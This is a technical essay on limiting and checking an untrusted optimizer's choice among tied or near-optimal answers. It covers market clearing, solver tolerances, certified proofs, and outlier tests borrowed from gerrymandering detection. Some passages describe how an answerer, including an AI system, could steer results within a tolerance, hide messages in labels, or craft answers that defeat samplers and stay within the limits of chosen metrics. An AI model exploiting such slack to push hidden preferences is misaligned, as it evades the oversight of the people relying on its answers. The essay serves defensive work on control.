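(The first two steps treat sellers the same way when the price is at its minimum.) The list combines several of the rules above. The steps are ranked aims, the priority numbers set a fixed order, and the squared costs make the flows unique for the same reason that choosing the smallest sum of squares gives a unique answer. These are the rules as of August 2024. The NEMO Committee, the exchanges' joint body, includes an updated description from December 2025 in its *Publications* list.

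Equal sharing gives buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose buyers in one zone order 1,000 megawatts at any price and buyers in another order 3,000, but only 3,000 are available. Each zone gets 75% of its order, so the first zone gets 750. If its buyers order 2,000 instead, each zone gets 60%, and the first zone receives 1,200 at the other's expense. Exaggerating is risky, though. If there is enough power after all, the buyers have to buy 1,000 megawatts that they don't need, and during a shortage every megawatt costs the maximum price. Priority numbers are harder to exploit. A seller who dislikes his position can avoid the tie by offering power for a cent less, which costs him little and does buyers no harm.

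None of the five steps applies to the all-or-nothing orders, which are the hard part of the problem. Suppose two companies offer identical blocks of power and there is room for only one. The algorithm replaces its best solution only when it finds a better one, so the company whose block turns up first in the search wins. The algorithm also stops at a time limit, possibly before reaching the optimum.

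The exchanges do make sure that a second run gives the same result. EUPHEMIA works on several parts of the search at once, and small differences in speed could change which solution it finds first. It can therefore measure time in computing steps instead of seconds, so that a repeated run on the same machine takes the same path. A regulator can repeat the run to confirm that nobody tampered with the result afterwards. But the losing company still doesn't learn why the other block won, and a different version of the software might have picked its block instead.

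## What a tie-breaking rule costs to compute and to check

With a tie-breaking rule, the answerer has to find the prescribed answer instead of any optimal one, and the recipient has to check that the answer is the prescribed one. How much work this adds depends mainly on how hard the original problem is and how many decisions the rule has to settle.

### Linear programs, routes and matchings

A fixed tie-breaking order adds little computation to solving a linear program. Suppose suppliers V and W both charge 50 euros a unit, S charges 51, and the buyer needs 100 units and breaks ties in the order V, W, S. After finding the optimum of 5,000 euros, the answerer maximizes each supplier's share in turn without raising the bill. A problem with n variables needs at most n further linear programs of almost the same size. Each can start from the previous plan, which still satisfies every constraint,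 so it usually solves much faster than the original.

The certificate for the optimum can shorten the work. It gives S a margin of one euro, so no optimal plan buys from S. Once the answerer removes S, it no longer needs the limit on the bill, because every way of buying exactly 100 units from V and W is optimal. The Gurobi manual page *Multiple Objectives* describes a similar method for linear programs with ranked objectives, in which the solver uses such margins to decide which variables to fix before it moves on to the next objective.

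The buyer can also get the prescribed plan from one solve by taking a cent off V's price and half a cent off W's. In a large problem it may be hard to tell how small the discounts must be to leave the optimum unchanged. A program can avoid the question by storing the discounts separately from the prices and using them only when two plans cost the same.

Ties between shortest routes can be broken the same way, but the program has to handle more numbers. *Multiple-Source Shortest Paths in Embedded Graphs* (2012) notes that with a separate discount for every road, a simple program takes time proportional to the size of the network for each addition or comparison, and then gives a more efficient method. *Fully dynamic all-pairs shortest paths with worst-case update-time revisited* (2016) reports that Cabello, Chambers and Erickson adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest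 routes, to return the shortest route that comes first in a fixed order. This multiplies the running time by a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of junctions. For a million junctions, log n is about 20. For networks that can be drawn without crossings, *Min st-Cut Oracle for Planar Graphs with Near-Linear Preprocessing Time* (2010) makes shortest routes unique, which multiplies the preparatory work by a factor of log² n.

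Random discounts need fewer digits than a fixed order. *Fully-Dynamic All-Pairs Shortest Paths* (2023) multiplies every road's length by n¹⁰, where n is the number of junctions, then adds n⁹ and a random number. All shortest routes are then unique with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n³. In a network of 1,000 junctions, this adds about 100 binary digits to each length and fails at most once in a billion draws. A fixed order that gives each road half the discount of the one before would add one digit to each length for every road in the network, or several thousand digits. The random method's guarantee holds only for the network as it is when the numbers are drawn. Later changes may create new ties, so the method draws new numbers from time to time.

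Longer numbers slow down algorithms that rely on short ones for their speed. *Improved Distance Sensitivity Oracles with Subcubic Preprocessing Time* (2020) rules out random discounts because its fast methods for finding all shortest routes in a network need small whole numbers. It breaks ties by a different method. The bound on that method's running time grows with the square root of the largest length, so lengths 10³⁰ times as large would multiply the bound by 10¹⁵.

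Matching problems, such as assigning workers to shifts, also stay easy. With 100 workers and 100 shifts there are 10,000 possible pairs, so discounts that halve from one pair to the next would give each cost about 3,000 decimal digits. That slows each addition by a factor of a hundred or more, but the number of steps stays the same. The answerer can instead use the certificate to delete every pair that no optimal assignment contains. Any complete assignment from the remaining pairs is optimal, so each later stage is an ordinary matching problem. This method works only for exact ties. With a tolerance, the limit on cost can make the problem much harder, as in the hospital example with Ann and Ben.

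### Integer programs

Breaking ties in an integer program can take up to one more hard solve for each yes-or-no decision. In the procedure that Demeulemeester and colleagues describe, the answerer tries forcing in the twins, then A, then B, then C, and keeps each application that still allows a full intake. The school's four applications therefore take four further solves.

The answerer can often skip a solve, because the latest answer may already include the next person in the order. Otherwise, the solve only needs to determine whether any optimal answer includes that person, so it can stop as soon as the bound falls below the known optimum.

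*The complexity of optimization problems* (Krentel, 1988) shows that finding the first solution in a fixed order is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to NP questions. Finding the optimum of an integer program is equally hard in this sense, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

Ranked aims take fewer solves than a fixed order, because each aim needs only one. The UK's five criteria for kidney exchange need at most five, and Spain's programme uses four. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey, describes four ways to speed this up:

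- The solver removes exchanges that can't appear in any optimal plan under the ranked criteria.
- It assumes that an early criterion reaches its proven bound and goes straight on to the next. If no plan reaches the bound, it goes back.
- It uses multipliers to fix variables, much as the buyer can rule out S.
- It switches to a different formulation of the problem when that suits the current criterion better.

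Unlike the rules that hide ties by forbidding some of the optimal answers, these shortcuts leave the prescribed answer in place.

### How many bonuses fit into one solve

Adding bonuses to the objective can replace all these solves with one, but each bonus is half the previous one, so they soon become smaller than the solver's tolerance. With n people, the smallest bonus is 1/2ⁿ, and the total bonuses of two tied answers may differ by only that much. Suppose the optimum is 1 and the solver stops at a relative gap of 0.0001, Gurobi's usual default. The 13th bonus is about 0.00012 and the 14th about 0.00006, so with 14 or more people, the solver can stop before it finds the prescribed answer.

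A larger optimum lowers this limit, because the gap is a fraction of the optimum. Suppose a school has ten free places and receives eleven applications, one from a class of ten pupils who will come only together and ten from single pupils. The class is first in the order and gets a bonus of ½. The single pupils get ¼, ⅛ and so on down to 1/2048, which add up to ½ minus 1/2048. The class therefore scores 10.5, and the ten single pupils together score about 10.4995. At a gap of 0.0001, the solver may return any answer within about 0.001 of the best score, so it can admit the single pupils instead of the class and report the result as optimal.

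If the optimum is 10,000, the default gap allows an error of one unit, which is more than all the bonuses combined. The bonuses then can't guarantee that the solver returns the solution the tie-breaking rule selects.

Setting the gap to zero helps only up to a point, because computers usually store a number with 53 binary digits. If a kidney-exchange plan has up to 30 transplants, the number of transplants takes five digits, which leaves room for the bonuses of 48 patients. Solvers' other tolerances cause trouble with fewer patients. Gurobi warns that when several objectives are blended into one, the solver may in effect ignore any objective with a weight below one millionth, and the 20th bonus is already smaller than that.

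Demeulemeester and colleagues avoid the limit by working in blocks. They add bonuses for only as many people as the solver's precision allows, fix the outcome for those people, and go on to the next block. With a precision of 0.00001, a block can hold 16 people, so 70 people take five solves. The precision must be measured in the objective's units. For a plan with 30 transplants, a relative gap of 0.00001 is 0.0003 in those units, which reduces the blocks to 11 people.

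Random bonuses also avoid the limit. Suppose each of n people is given a random whole number between 1 and N as a bonus. By the isolation lemma (Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani, 1987), the probability that exactly one of the tied answers has the highest total is at least 1 − n/N. For 70 people and N = 70,000, that is 99.9%, and the total is at most 4.9 million, which takes 23 binary digits instead of 70. However, the recipient no longer controls each person's chances, which can leave some people with almost none, as in the kidney-exchange tests. Random bonuses are better suited to ties in which nobody has a claim to equal treatment, such as a choice between two circuits.

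Bonuses can also slow down the solver. Suppose it has found a plan with 30 transplants and reaches a case with an upper bound of 30.9. Without bonuses, it can drop the case because the number of transplants must be whole. With bonuses, the case might contain another plan with 30 transplants and a higher bonus, so the solver has to keep searching. Staged solving keeps this shortcut for the original objective.

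### Ranked objectives after an approximate solve

Staged solving needs an exact optimum at each stage, but commercial solvers don't provide one by default. When Gurobi optimizes ranked objectives for an integer program, it makes one pass for each level of priority. After the first pass, it limits the cost for later passes to the highest of three values:

- the cost of the best plan it has found
- the proven bound plus the permitted relative gap
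- the proven bound plus the permitted absolute gap.

Suppose again that the buyer's 100 units belong to a project whose cheapest plan costs 100,000 euros and buys everything from W. S charges one euro more per unit, and both W and S sell only whole units. The buyer wants the lowest total cost and, if plans tie, as many units as possible from S, a local firm. The cheapest plan is unique, so S should get nothing.

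With a relative gap of 0.0001, the first pass can stop when its bound is anywhere between 99,990 and 100,000 euros. If it stops at 99,995, the cost limit for the second pass is 100,005 euros, and its plan buys five units from S. If the first pass proves the optimum exactly, the limit is 100,010 euros and the plan buys ten units from S. The plan buys nothing from S only if the first pass stops at the weakest permitted bound, 99,990 euros.

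An untrusted answerer that controls where the first pass stops can therefore give S anything from 0 to 10 units. A check with a tolerance of 0.01% and no tie-breaking rule allows the same range.

Users run into this by accident. In *Error when solving a Multi-objective Optimization model*, a question on Gurobi's support forum, Marta described a problem whose first objective was 1181 when she optimized it alone. When she ranked a second objective below it, the solver returned 1182 for the first and improved the second from 57 to 33. A reply explained that the solver counts the gap towards the worsening it allows in the first objective. She fixed this by setting the permitted absolute worsening to zero.

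For problems with several objectives, Gurobi doesn't report a bound or a gap. If the problem is a linear program, it also doesn't return the multipliers that would serve as a certificate. To check the result, the recipient can solve each stage as a separate problem with a gap of zero, or ask the answerer to do so and send a proof for each stage.

### Checking a prescribed answer

When aims are ranked, each one needs its own proof that no plan does better on it without doing worse on a higher-ranked aim. The UK's five criteria would therefore need five proofs.

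Breaking ties by a fixed order takes fewer proofs than stages, because the recipient can check part of the claim from the answer itself. If the answerer proposes "twins and A", the recipient can see that the twins and A get places. The answerer only has to prove that no selection fills more than three places, and that no full intake with the twins and A also includes B or C. In a kidney exchange where 40 of 70 patients get a transplant, this takes at most 31 proofs, one for the number of transplants and one for each of the 30 patients left out.

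One optimality proof is enough if the recipient puts the bonuses into the objective. With the order twins, A, B, C, the school's weights were 40, 20, 18 and 17, and "twins and A" scored 60. To prove that nothing scores higher, the answerer can value each place at 18 points:

- Three places are worth at most 54 points.
- The twins score 4 points more than their two places are worth, and A scores 2 more than one place.
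- B scores exactly what a place is worth, and C scores 1 less.

No selection can therefore score more than 54 + 4 + 2 = 60. A selection reaches 60 only if it fills the school and includes the twins and A, so the same proof covers the full intake and the tie-break. The bonuses 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a different total for every combination of applicants, so no two tied selections can have the same score, and the answerer does not have to prove separately that the answer is unique.

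The VeriPB format can already express such a proof, because the objective with bonuses is an ordinary objective. The recipient has to check that the file contains her own bonuses, since a valid proof with a different tie-breaking order would support a different answer.

With thousands of variables, the weights become unwieldy, since the largest has as many binary digits as there are variables. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) defines a fixed order in VeriPB with extra variables that carry the comparison from one position to the next. The size of the proof that this order is consistent, and the time to check it, grow only in proportion to the number of variables. Showing that no optimal answer comes earlier in the order requires a separate proof, which can still take as long as any other proof about an integer program.

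Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, measured how much computation it takes to certify answers to problems with several objectives. In a MaxSAT problem, the solver looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions at the lowest penalty. With several objectives, it finds one answer for each combination of objective values in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

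In one of their examples, with two penalties to minimize, the combinations are (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 3). A recipient who ranks the first penalty above the second needs only (4, 8), so the full proof proves more than she needs. One of the algorithms they certified finds (4, 8) first, by minimizing the first penalty and then the second with the first held fixed.

Jabs and colleagues tested three algorithms on 300 problems with two to five objectives. Writing the proofs added an average of 14% to 29% to the solving time, depending on the algorithm, and pushed at most three problems past the one-hour limit. Checking took on average 19 to 48 times as long as solving, whereas Koops and colleagues measured a median of 1.43 times for a single objective. The two figures come from different solvers and problems, and a few very slow cases affect an average more than a median. Jabs and colleagues give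 times but no file sizes.

Their method also needs two checks that the VeriPB program doesn't make. The proof must begin by loading the order that compares answers on all objectives, and it must never load another. Jabs and colleagues point out that this is easy to verify by searching the file for further lines that load an order. A recipient who doesn't trust the answerer has to run that search.

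A proof of this kind gives only one answer for each combination, so it doesn't show whether other answers have the same values on every objective. If the recipient ends her list with a fixed order, the answerer has to prove that stage too.

### Measured times

Demeulemeester and colleagues timed random serial dictatorship on their kidney-exchange and scheduling problems. They could use bonuses in kidney exchange, but bonuses can't handle degrees of lateness, so they solved the scheduling problems in stages. The table gives average times in seconds. In the scheduling problems, the due dates fall within the first 5%, 25% or 50% of the total working time.

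| Problem | One optimum | Prescribed answer | Finding out whom the tie affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange, 30 pairs | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.158 |
| Kidney exchange, 50 pairs | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.469 |
| Kidney exchange, 70 pairs | 0.029 | 0.054 | 1.046 |
| 25 jobs, due dates within 5% | 0.262 | 2.548 | 11.131 |
| 25 jobs, due dates within 25% | 0.626 | 2.494 | 22.527 |
| 25 jobs, due dates within 50% | 1.053 | 5.143 | 79.118 |

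In kidney exchange, computing the prescribed answer took about as long as computing any optimal answer for pools of up to 50 pairs, and almost twice as long for pools of 70. In the largest pools the tie affected about 30 patients on average, or about two blocks of 16, so two solves would explain the difference. In scheduling, computing the prescribed answer took between four and ten times as long as finding one optimum, which is less than the number of stages would suggest. Dividing by the average number of customers the tie affected gives a time per stage of between a quarter and half the time taken to find the optimum.

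These times cover only the people whose outcome depends on the tie and exclude the test that identifies them. The test took much longer than the tie-break. A recipient who uses a fixed order can skip the test and apply the order to everyone, but this requires more bonuses or more stages. The leximin and Nash lotteries need the test first, and then took another 1.7 and 14.4 seconds for 70 pairs. The uniform lottery took 116 seconds, although the researchers stopped it at 1,000 plans.

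All these problems are small enough to solve exactly within about a second. They show how the computation needed to break ties compares with that needed to find an optimum, but the ratio could be quite different for much larger problems.

### When the cost is too high

Whether a tie-breaking rule is practical depends on how long one exact solve takes. Suppose a problem has 100 yes-or-no decisions. If each solve takes a minute, breaking ties one decision at a time in a fixed order takes under two hours. If each solve takes eight hours, those 100 stages could take 33 days. Grouping the decisions into blocks of 13 would cut this to eight solves, or 64 hours. Using random bonuses instead would take 16 hours, with one solve for the optimum and another for the bonuses.

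Checking can take longer than all of this. If it takes 48 times as long as solving, a proof that took eight hours to find takes 16 days to check.

Some ties can be broken without the solver. The haulier with ten identical trucks can sort the ten routes by their first stop and give them to trucks 1 to 10 in that order. This removes all the relabelled versions of a plan in a fraction of a second, along with any message that an answerer hid in the labels. The recipient then needs the tie-breaking order only for decisions that change more than the labels.

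Tie-breaking can take too long to be practical when scheduling power stations. Even at one minute per stage, applying a fixed order to all 24,264 on-or-off variables in Eldridge and O'Neill's model of the PJM market could take almost 17 days. Handling the variables in blocks of 13 would still take 31 hours, far longer than the operator has. Random bonuses would need just one more solve, but it could start only after the solver had proven the exact optimum, which operators rarely wait for.

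## Limiting the choice when an exact answer is out of reach

An electricity grid operator without time to prove an exact optimum has to accept answers within a tolerance. To take the choice away from the answerer, it could ask for the best answer by a second criterion, such as the least polluting schedule within 1% of the lowest cost. But finding that schedule, and proving that no other schedule within the cost limit pollutes less, is itself an exact optimization problem, and may be as hard as the one the operator gave up on. If the operator accepts a schedule that is nearly the least polluting, the answerer can again choose among schedules.

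The request also depends on an optimum that nobody knows. If the answerer estimates the optimum itself, it can change the cost limit, just as it could by choosing where a solver's first pass stopped.

### A fixed ceiling with a convex second criterion

A recipient can remove the dependence on the optimum by publishing the limit as a sum of money. Take the buyer who needs 100 units, with supplier W charging 50 euros a unit and supplier S charging 51. She announces a ceiling of 5,050 euros and asks for the plan with the smallest sum of squares under it. If w and s are the units from W and S, they add up to 100, and so

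w² + s² = 5,000 + (w − 50)² + (s − 50)².

The lowest possible sum is 5,000, and only the even split reaches it. The even split costs exactly 5,050 euros, so the answer is 50 units each from W and S. With a ceiling of 5,020 euros, S could supply at most 20 units, and the prescribed plan would be 80 from W and 20 from S.

When the constraints are linear and the variables can take any real value, solvers can minimize the sum of squares almost as easily as a linear objective, and the answerer can prove the result with a set of multipliers. The sum of squares is strictly convex, so only one plan has the smallest sum. The buyer doesn't need to know the lowest cost. If her ceiling is too low for any plan to meet, the answerer can prove that too, and she can raise it by steps she announced beforehand.

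A strictly convex criterion also limits the answerer when it is met only approximately. Suppose the buyer accepts any sum of squares within 1% of the minimum, up to 5,050. S must then be within five units of 50, and the ceiling rules out more than 50, so S gets between 45 and 50 units. A 1% tolerance on cost alone allowed anything from 0 to 50. In general, under linear constraints, a plan's sum of squares exceeds the minimum by at least the square of its distance from the prescribed plan. In a plan with many large items, 1% of the sum is larger, so a single small item can again vary more.

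The buyer pays 50 euros more than necessary. This is typical, because the plan that is best by another criterion tends to use up the whole allowance. She should therefore choose a criterion that is worth the extra money to her and a cost ceiling she is willing to reach. In return, her plan depends less on the data. For example, a 2% error in S's price moves the exact cost minimum from W to S but leaves the even split unchanged.

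The difficulty returns when quantities must be whole numbers, because several plans can share the smallest sum of squares, as with the crates of 20 units. In larger problems, proving that a sum is the smallest again requires working through a tree of cases. For power stations, the rule can still settle how much each running station produces once the on-or-off decisions are fixed, but it can't settle which stations run without a lot of computation.

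### Answers defined by a procedure

A recipient can ask for the output of a named program on named data instead of asking for a good answer. Suppose a van can carry 10 kilos, and there is one parcel of 6 kilos worth 66 euros and two of 5 kilos worth 50 euros each. The program loads parcels in order of value per kilo, highest first, skips any that no longer fit, and breaks ties by parcel number. It loads the 6-kilo parcel, and then neither of the others fits, so the load is worth 66 euros. Anyone who repeats the steps gets the same result.

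The best load is the two 5-kilo parcels, worth 100 euros, but the checker has to reject it. The answer is only as good as the procedure, so a more capable answerer can at most be faster. Even that speed is of little use if the recipient has to rerun everything to check the answer. She can avoid this by giving the same job to two answerers, at least one of whom must be honest. If their outputs differ, she repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their records disagree, then reruns only that step. For a run of a trillion steps, the search takes about 40 comparisons. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a program ran correctly, which take far less time to check than the run itself but usually far more to produce.

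The procedure can be sophisticated, such as a commercial solver in a fixed version, with fixed settings and, as in EUPHEMIA, a limit counted in computing steps. But solvers use random seeds, and someone who picks the seed after seeing the data can try many seeds and submit the result they like best. The recipient should fix the seed in advance or draw it at random once the data are final.

A capable answerer can still contribute by proposing a better procedure, as AlphaEvolve did with its scoring rule for Google's data centres. People can read and test such a rule before they adopt it. The answerer then chooses a rule without knowing the particular cases it will be applied to, though it could still propose a rule that consistently favours one kind of case.

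### Keeping what all accepted answers share

The buyer can also use only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the answerer's choice. Every plan that costs at most 5,050 euros buys at least 50 units from W. She can order those 50 units now and decide how to split the other 50 herself, since any split keeps the bill within the ceiling.

The range method finds these shared parts by computing the smallest amount of each item in any accepted plan. Every accepted plan contains all of these minimums, so ordering them rules out none of the plans. An untrusted answerer can supply the minimums with a proof, which prevents it from overstating them. If it proves only that W must supply at least 45 units, the buyer orders 45 and has a little more to decide, but still rules out no accepted plan.

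How useful the shared part is depends on the problem. In Neumann and Brown's European power model, planners could commit to the 500 gigawatts of wind power that every design within 10% of the lowest cost includes, and leave open how much of it is offshore. In the school example, no child is in all four full intakes, so the shared part is empty. A looser tolerance can shrink the shared part but can't enlarge it, because it adds answers that might lack something the others have.

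Someone then has to make the remaining choice, by lottery or by judgment. In the Longyearbyen study, where people decided, Vågerö and colleagues started the five sliders at a random design and marked the cheapest setting on each. The median participant chose a system that cost 91% more than the cheapest, within a limit of 125%. The researchers later asked how much extra cost was acceptable, and the median reply was 15%.

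Vågerö and colleagues doubt that participants fully understood the cost or who would bear it. But participants did use the sliders with some purpose, since those who said they cared about a particular measure, such as emissions, got a better result on it on average than those who didn't. Heat prices were the only exception. A recipient who lets others make the remaining choice should still set a limit on the cost that she is prepared to pay, since people may use most of it.

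### Testing an answer against random ones

If the recipient needs a complete answer and can't prescribe one, she can test whether the answer she received is unusual among those she would have accepted. The best-developed tests of this kind concern electoral maps in the United States. Each state draws districts that each elect one member of the House of Representatives. The districts must have nearly equal populations, be in one piece and, in many states, be reasonably compact. An enormous number of maps meet these conditions, so a party that controls the drawing can gerrymander by choosing one that wins it extra seats.

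Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, examined Pennsylvania's congressional district map. In 2012, Democrats won 50.2% of the state's House votes and Republicans 48.8%, but Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats. This alone doesn't prove manipulation, because Democrats often live close together in cities, which can reduce the number of seats they win even when no one has manipulated the map.

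The obvious test is to draw thousands of valid maps at random and compare. Computers do this with a random walk, which starts from some map and repeatedly picks a random precinct on the border between two districts, switching it to the other district if the resulting map is still valid. After enough steps, the map no longer depends on the starting point, but nobody knows how many steps are enough. Chikina and colleagues took 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and several districts were still roughly where they had started.

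Their test doesn't need the walk to get that far. It starts from the map under suspicion and records how biased each later map is. Suppose the original had been drawn at random from all valid maps, and let p be the chance that it is more biased than every other map on a walk of k steps. The argument that p must be small has three steps:

1. A random walk of this kind looks the same forwards and backwards. From any map in the middle of a walk, two independent walks lead away, one into the future and one into the past.
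2. For that map to be the most biased on the whole walk, it has to be the most biased on both sides. Averaged over all maps, the chance of this is at least p².
3. The walk has k + 1 positions, and only one of them can hold the most biased map. So (k + 1)p² is at most 1, and p is at most 1/√(k + 1).

More generally, a randomly drawn map has at most a √(2f) chance of being among the most biased fraction f of the maps on its own walk.

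Chikina and colleagues ran the test eight times, with four definitions of compactness and two measures of bias. One measure was the difference between the median and the mean of the Democratic vote share across districts, and the other was how much that share varies between districts, since mapmakers often pack the other party's voters into a few of them. The Pennsylvania map was an outlier in every run, with probabilities between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in a million. The smallest value in the paper, 8.1 in ten million, is slightly below the 1.3 in a million that the formula gives for a walk of this length. Under three of the four definitions of compactness, no map after the first 64 steps of random border changes had shares that varied as much as the original's, which is hard to explain unless somebody had placed the borders with care.

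The test shows that nobody drew the map at random from the valid ones. It doesn't show how many seats a typical map would give each party, or that the mapmaker's aim was improper. For instance, the real map splits fewer rural counties than a map from the random walk, and keeping counties whole is a legitimate aim that the simple definition of a valid map left out.

### Outlier tests in court

Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* that an expert witness presented this work in a 2018 case in which Pennsylvania's courts found the map unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court later ruled that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, but cases continue in state courts. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) report in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* that one of them also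 used the methods successfully in North Carolina. Their improved test runs several independent walks from the same map. Suppose the map is among the most biased millionth of the maps on each of ten walks. That result has a probability of at most about 3 in a billion, unless the map is among the 0.01% of valid maps most likely to stand out in this way.

Mapmakers can use the same comparison in their defence. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026) describes how Colorado's redistricting commission hired mathematicians to compare its drafts with random maps as it drew them, and later relied on the analysis before the state's Supreme Court. The paper also covers the use of such comparisons to show a mapmaker's intent. *Seed-Fill-Shift-Repair* notes that a 2019 case in Ohio raised the question of whether the sampling programs must be public.

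Clark and colleagues measured how often the improved test detects a biased map. They generated maps of North Carolina to favour one party on one of five measures, then tested each map on that measure. The test used 32 walks of 200,000 steps each and a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Measure of bias | Biased maps that the test caught |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (average difference in how the map treats the two parties, over all vote shares) | 98% |
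| Efficiency gap (difference between the parties' wasted votes) | 76% |
| Median minus mean vote share | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias (difference in how the map treats the parties at one vote share) | 0.5% |

The two measures at the bottom can take only a few values, so small changes to the map rarely affect them, which may be why the test does badly on them. These maps were also much more biased than real gerrymanders. On unbiased maps, the test gave no false alarms except with the efficiency gap, where the rate was 2%.

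### Applying the test to an optimizer's answer

The test needs one change for optimization problems, because the best answer is often an extreme one. The cheapest plan for the two-supplier order gives S nothing, while a random plan under the ceiling gives S 25 units on average, so the unchanged test would wrongly flag the optimum as biased towards W. The buyer should compare a plan only with accepted plans that cost no more than it does. The optimum then has no other plans to be compared with and passes, while a plan that gives S 50 units is flagged as the one that favours S the most. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* describes a similar adjustment by Professor Moon Duchin in a redistricting case, where she showed that a plan's racial outcomes were unusual even among plans with a similar Republican advantage.

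For linear programs, the recipient can sample more directly. Once ORACLE has mapped the accepted set, Turan and colleagues can draw designs spread evenly over it with almost no computation. If a proposed design favours a particular company more than all of 999 random designs do, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. A random walk starting from the proposed design needs about two million steps to give the same assurance.

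An answerer that knows the sampling method might supply an answer that defeats it. ReCom, the leading program for sampling electoral maps, merges two neighbouring districts and splits them again along a randomly chosen line. In *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, Gold (2026) constructed three-district maps from which ReCom almost never moves. Merging any two neighbours gives three large areas joined by a corridor two blocks wide, and a random split almost never produces two halves of equal population. If each half of the corridor is 400 blocks long, the chance of success per attempt is below one in eight billion. A walk that never leaves its starting map can't show that the map is unusual. Gold's maps contain long, thin tendrils that a compactness rule would probably forbid, and ReCom works well in practice, but a recipient can't assume that a sampler will work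 when started from any answer she is given.

### Leanings that nobody thought to test

The main limit of these tests is that they find only the biases someone looks for. In the example of the 100 small farms, a random choice is as likely to pick the 50 that belong to one person as any other 50, so only a buyer who checks who owns the farms would find that choice suspicious. Similarly, a mapmaker could pass every test for partisan bias and still draw a particular rival's home out of her district.

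The recipient can't make up for this by looking for oddities afterwards, because every answer is unusual in some respect. Chikina and colleagues warn against tailoring the measure to the map after seeing it. They used the median-minus-mean measure partly because its use dates back to the 19th century. A recipient with a list of 1,000 leanings can test them all if she makes each test stricter. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, she must limit the risk in each test to 1 in 20,000, which takes a walk of about 800 million steps. That is feasible for electoral maps, but testing all 10²⁹ groups of 50 farms is impossible.

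An answerer that knows the measures can also stay just within their limits. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, searched for maps that win one party as many districts as possible while keeping a standard measure of bias within fixed limits. They succeeded with each of four measures, and found one map with an extremely large number of Democratic districts on which all four looked acceptable. Comparing its seat count with those of random maps would have exposed it, but that comparison detects only bias that affects the number of seats.

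*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes accepting only answers in a randomly chosen group. This limits the answerer's choice whatever its aim, so no such list is needed.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it requires | Freedom left to the answerer | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling with a convex second criterion | Linear constraints, no whole-number decisions, a ceiling set in advance | None if the minimum is exact, little if it is nearly exact | Usually the whole allowance up to the ceiling |
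| Named procedure | Fixed program, data, settings and seed, and a way to check the run | None | Everything that the procedure misses |
| Shared part only | Proven bounds on each item, and someone to settle the rest | It can understate the shared part | Up to the ceiling, depending on who settles the rest |
| Outlier test | A way to sample accepted answers, and measures chosen in advance | Any leaning that is untested or too slight to stand out | Up to the tolerance |

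For the grid operator, a named procedure is the most practical of these, since the operator can run its own solver every day anyway. But the operator would then have to reject an AI system's schedule even if it were much cheaper. The operator could instead publish a margin and accept the AI system's schedule only when it costs less than the solver's by at least that much. The AI system could then choose only among schedules that save at least the margin. If the operator also calculates prices without looking at the schedule, the owners of the power stations have less reason to care which of those schedules the AI system picks.
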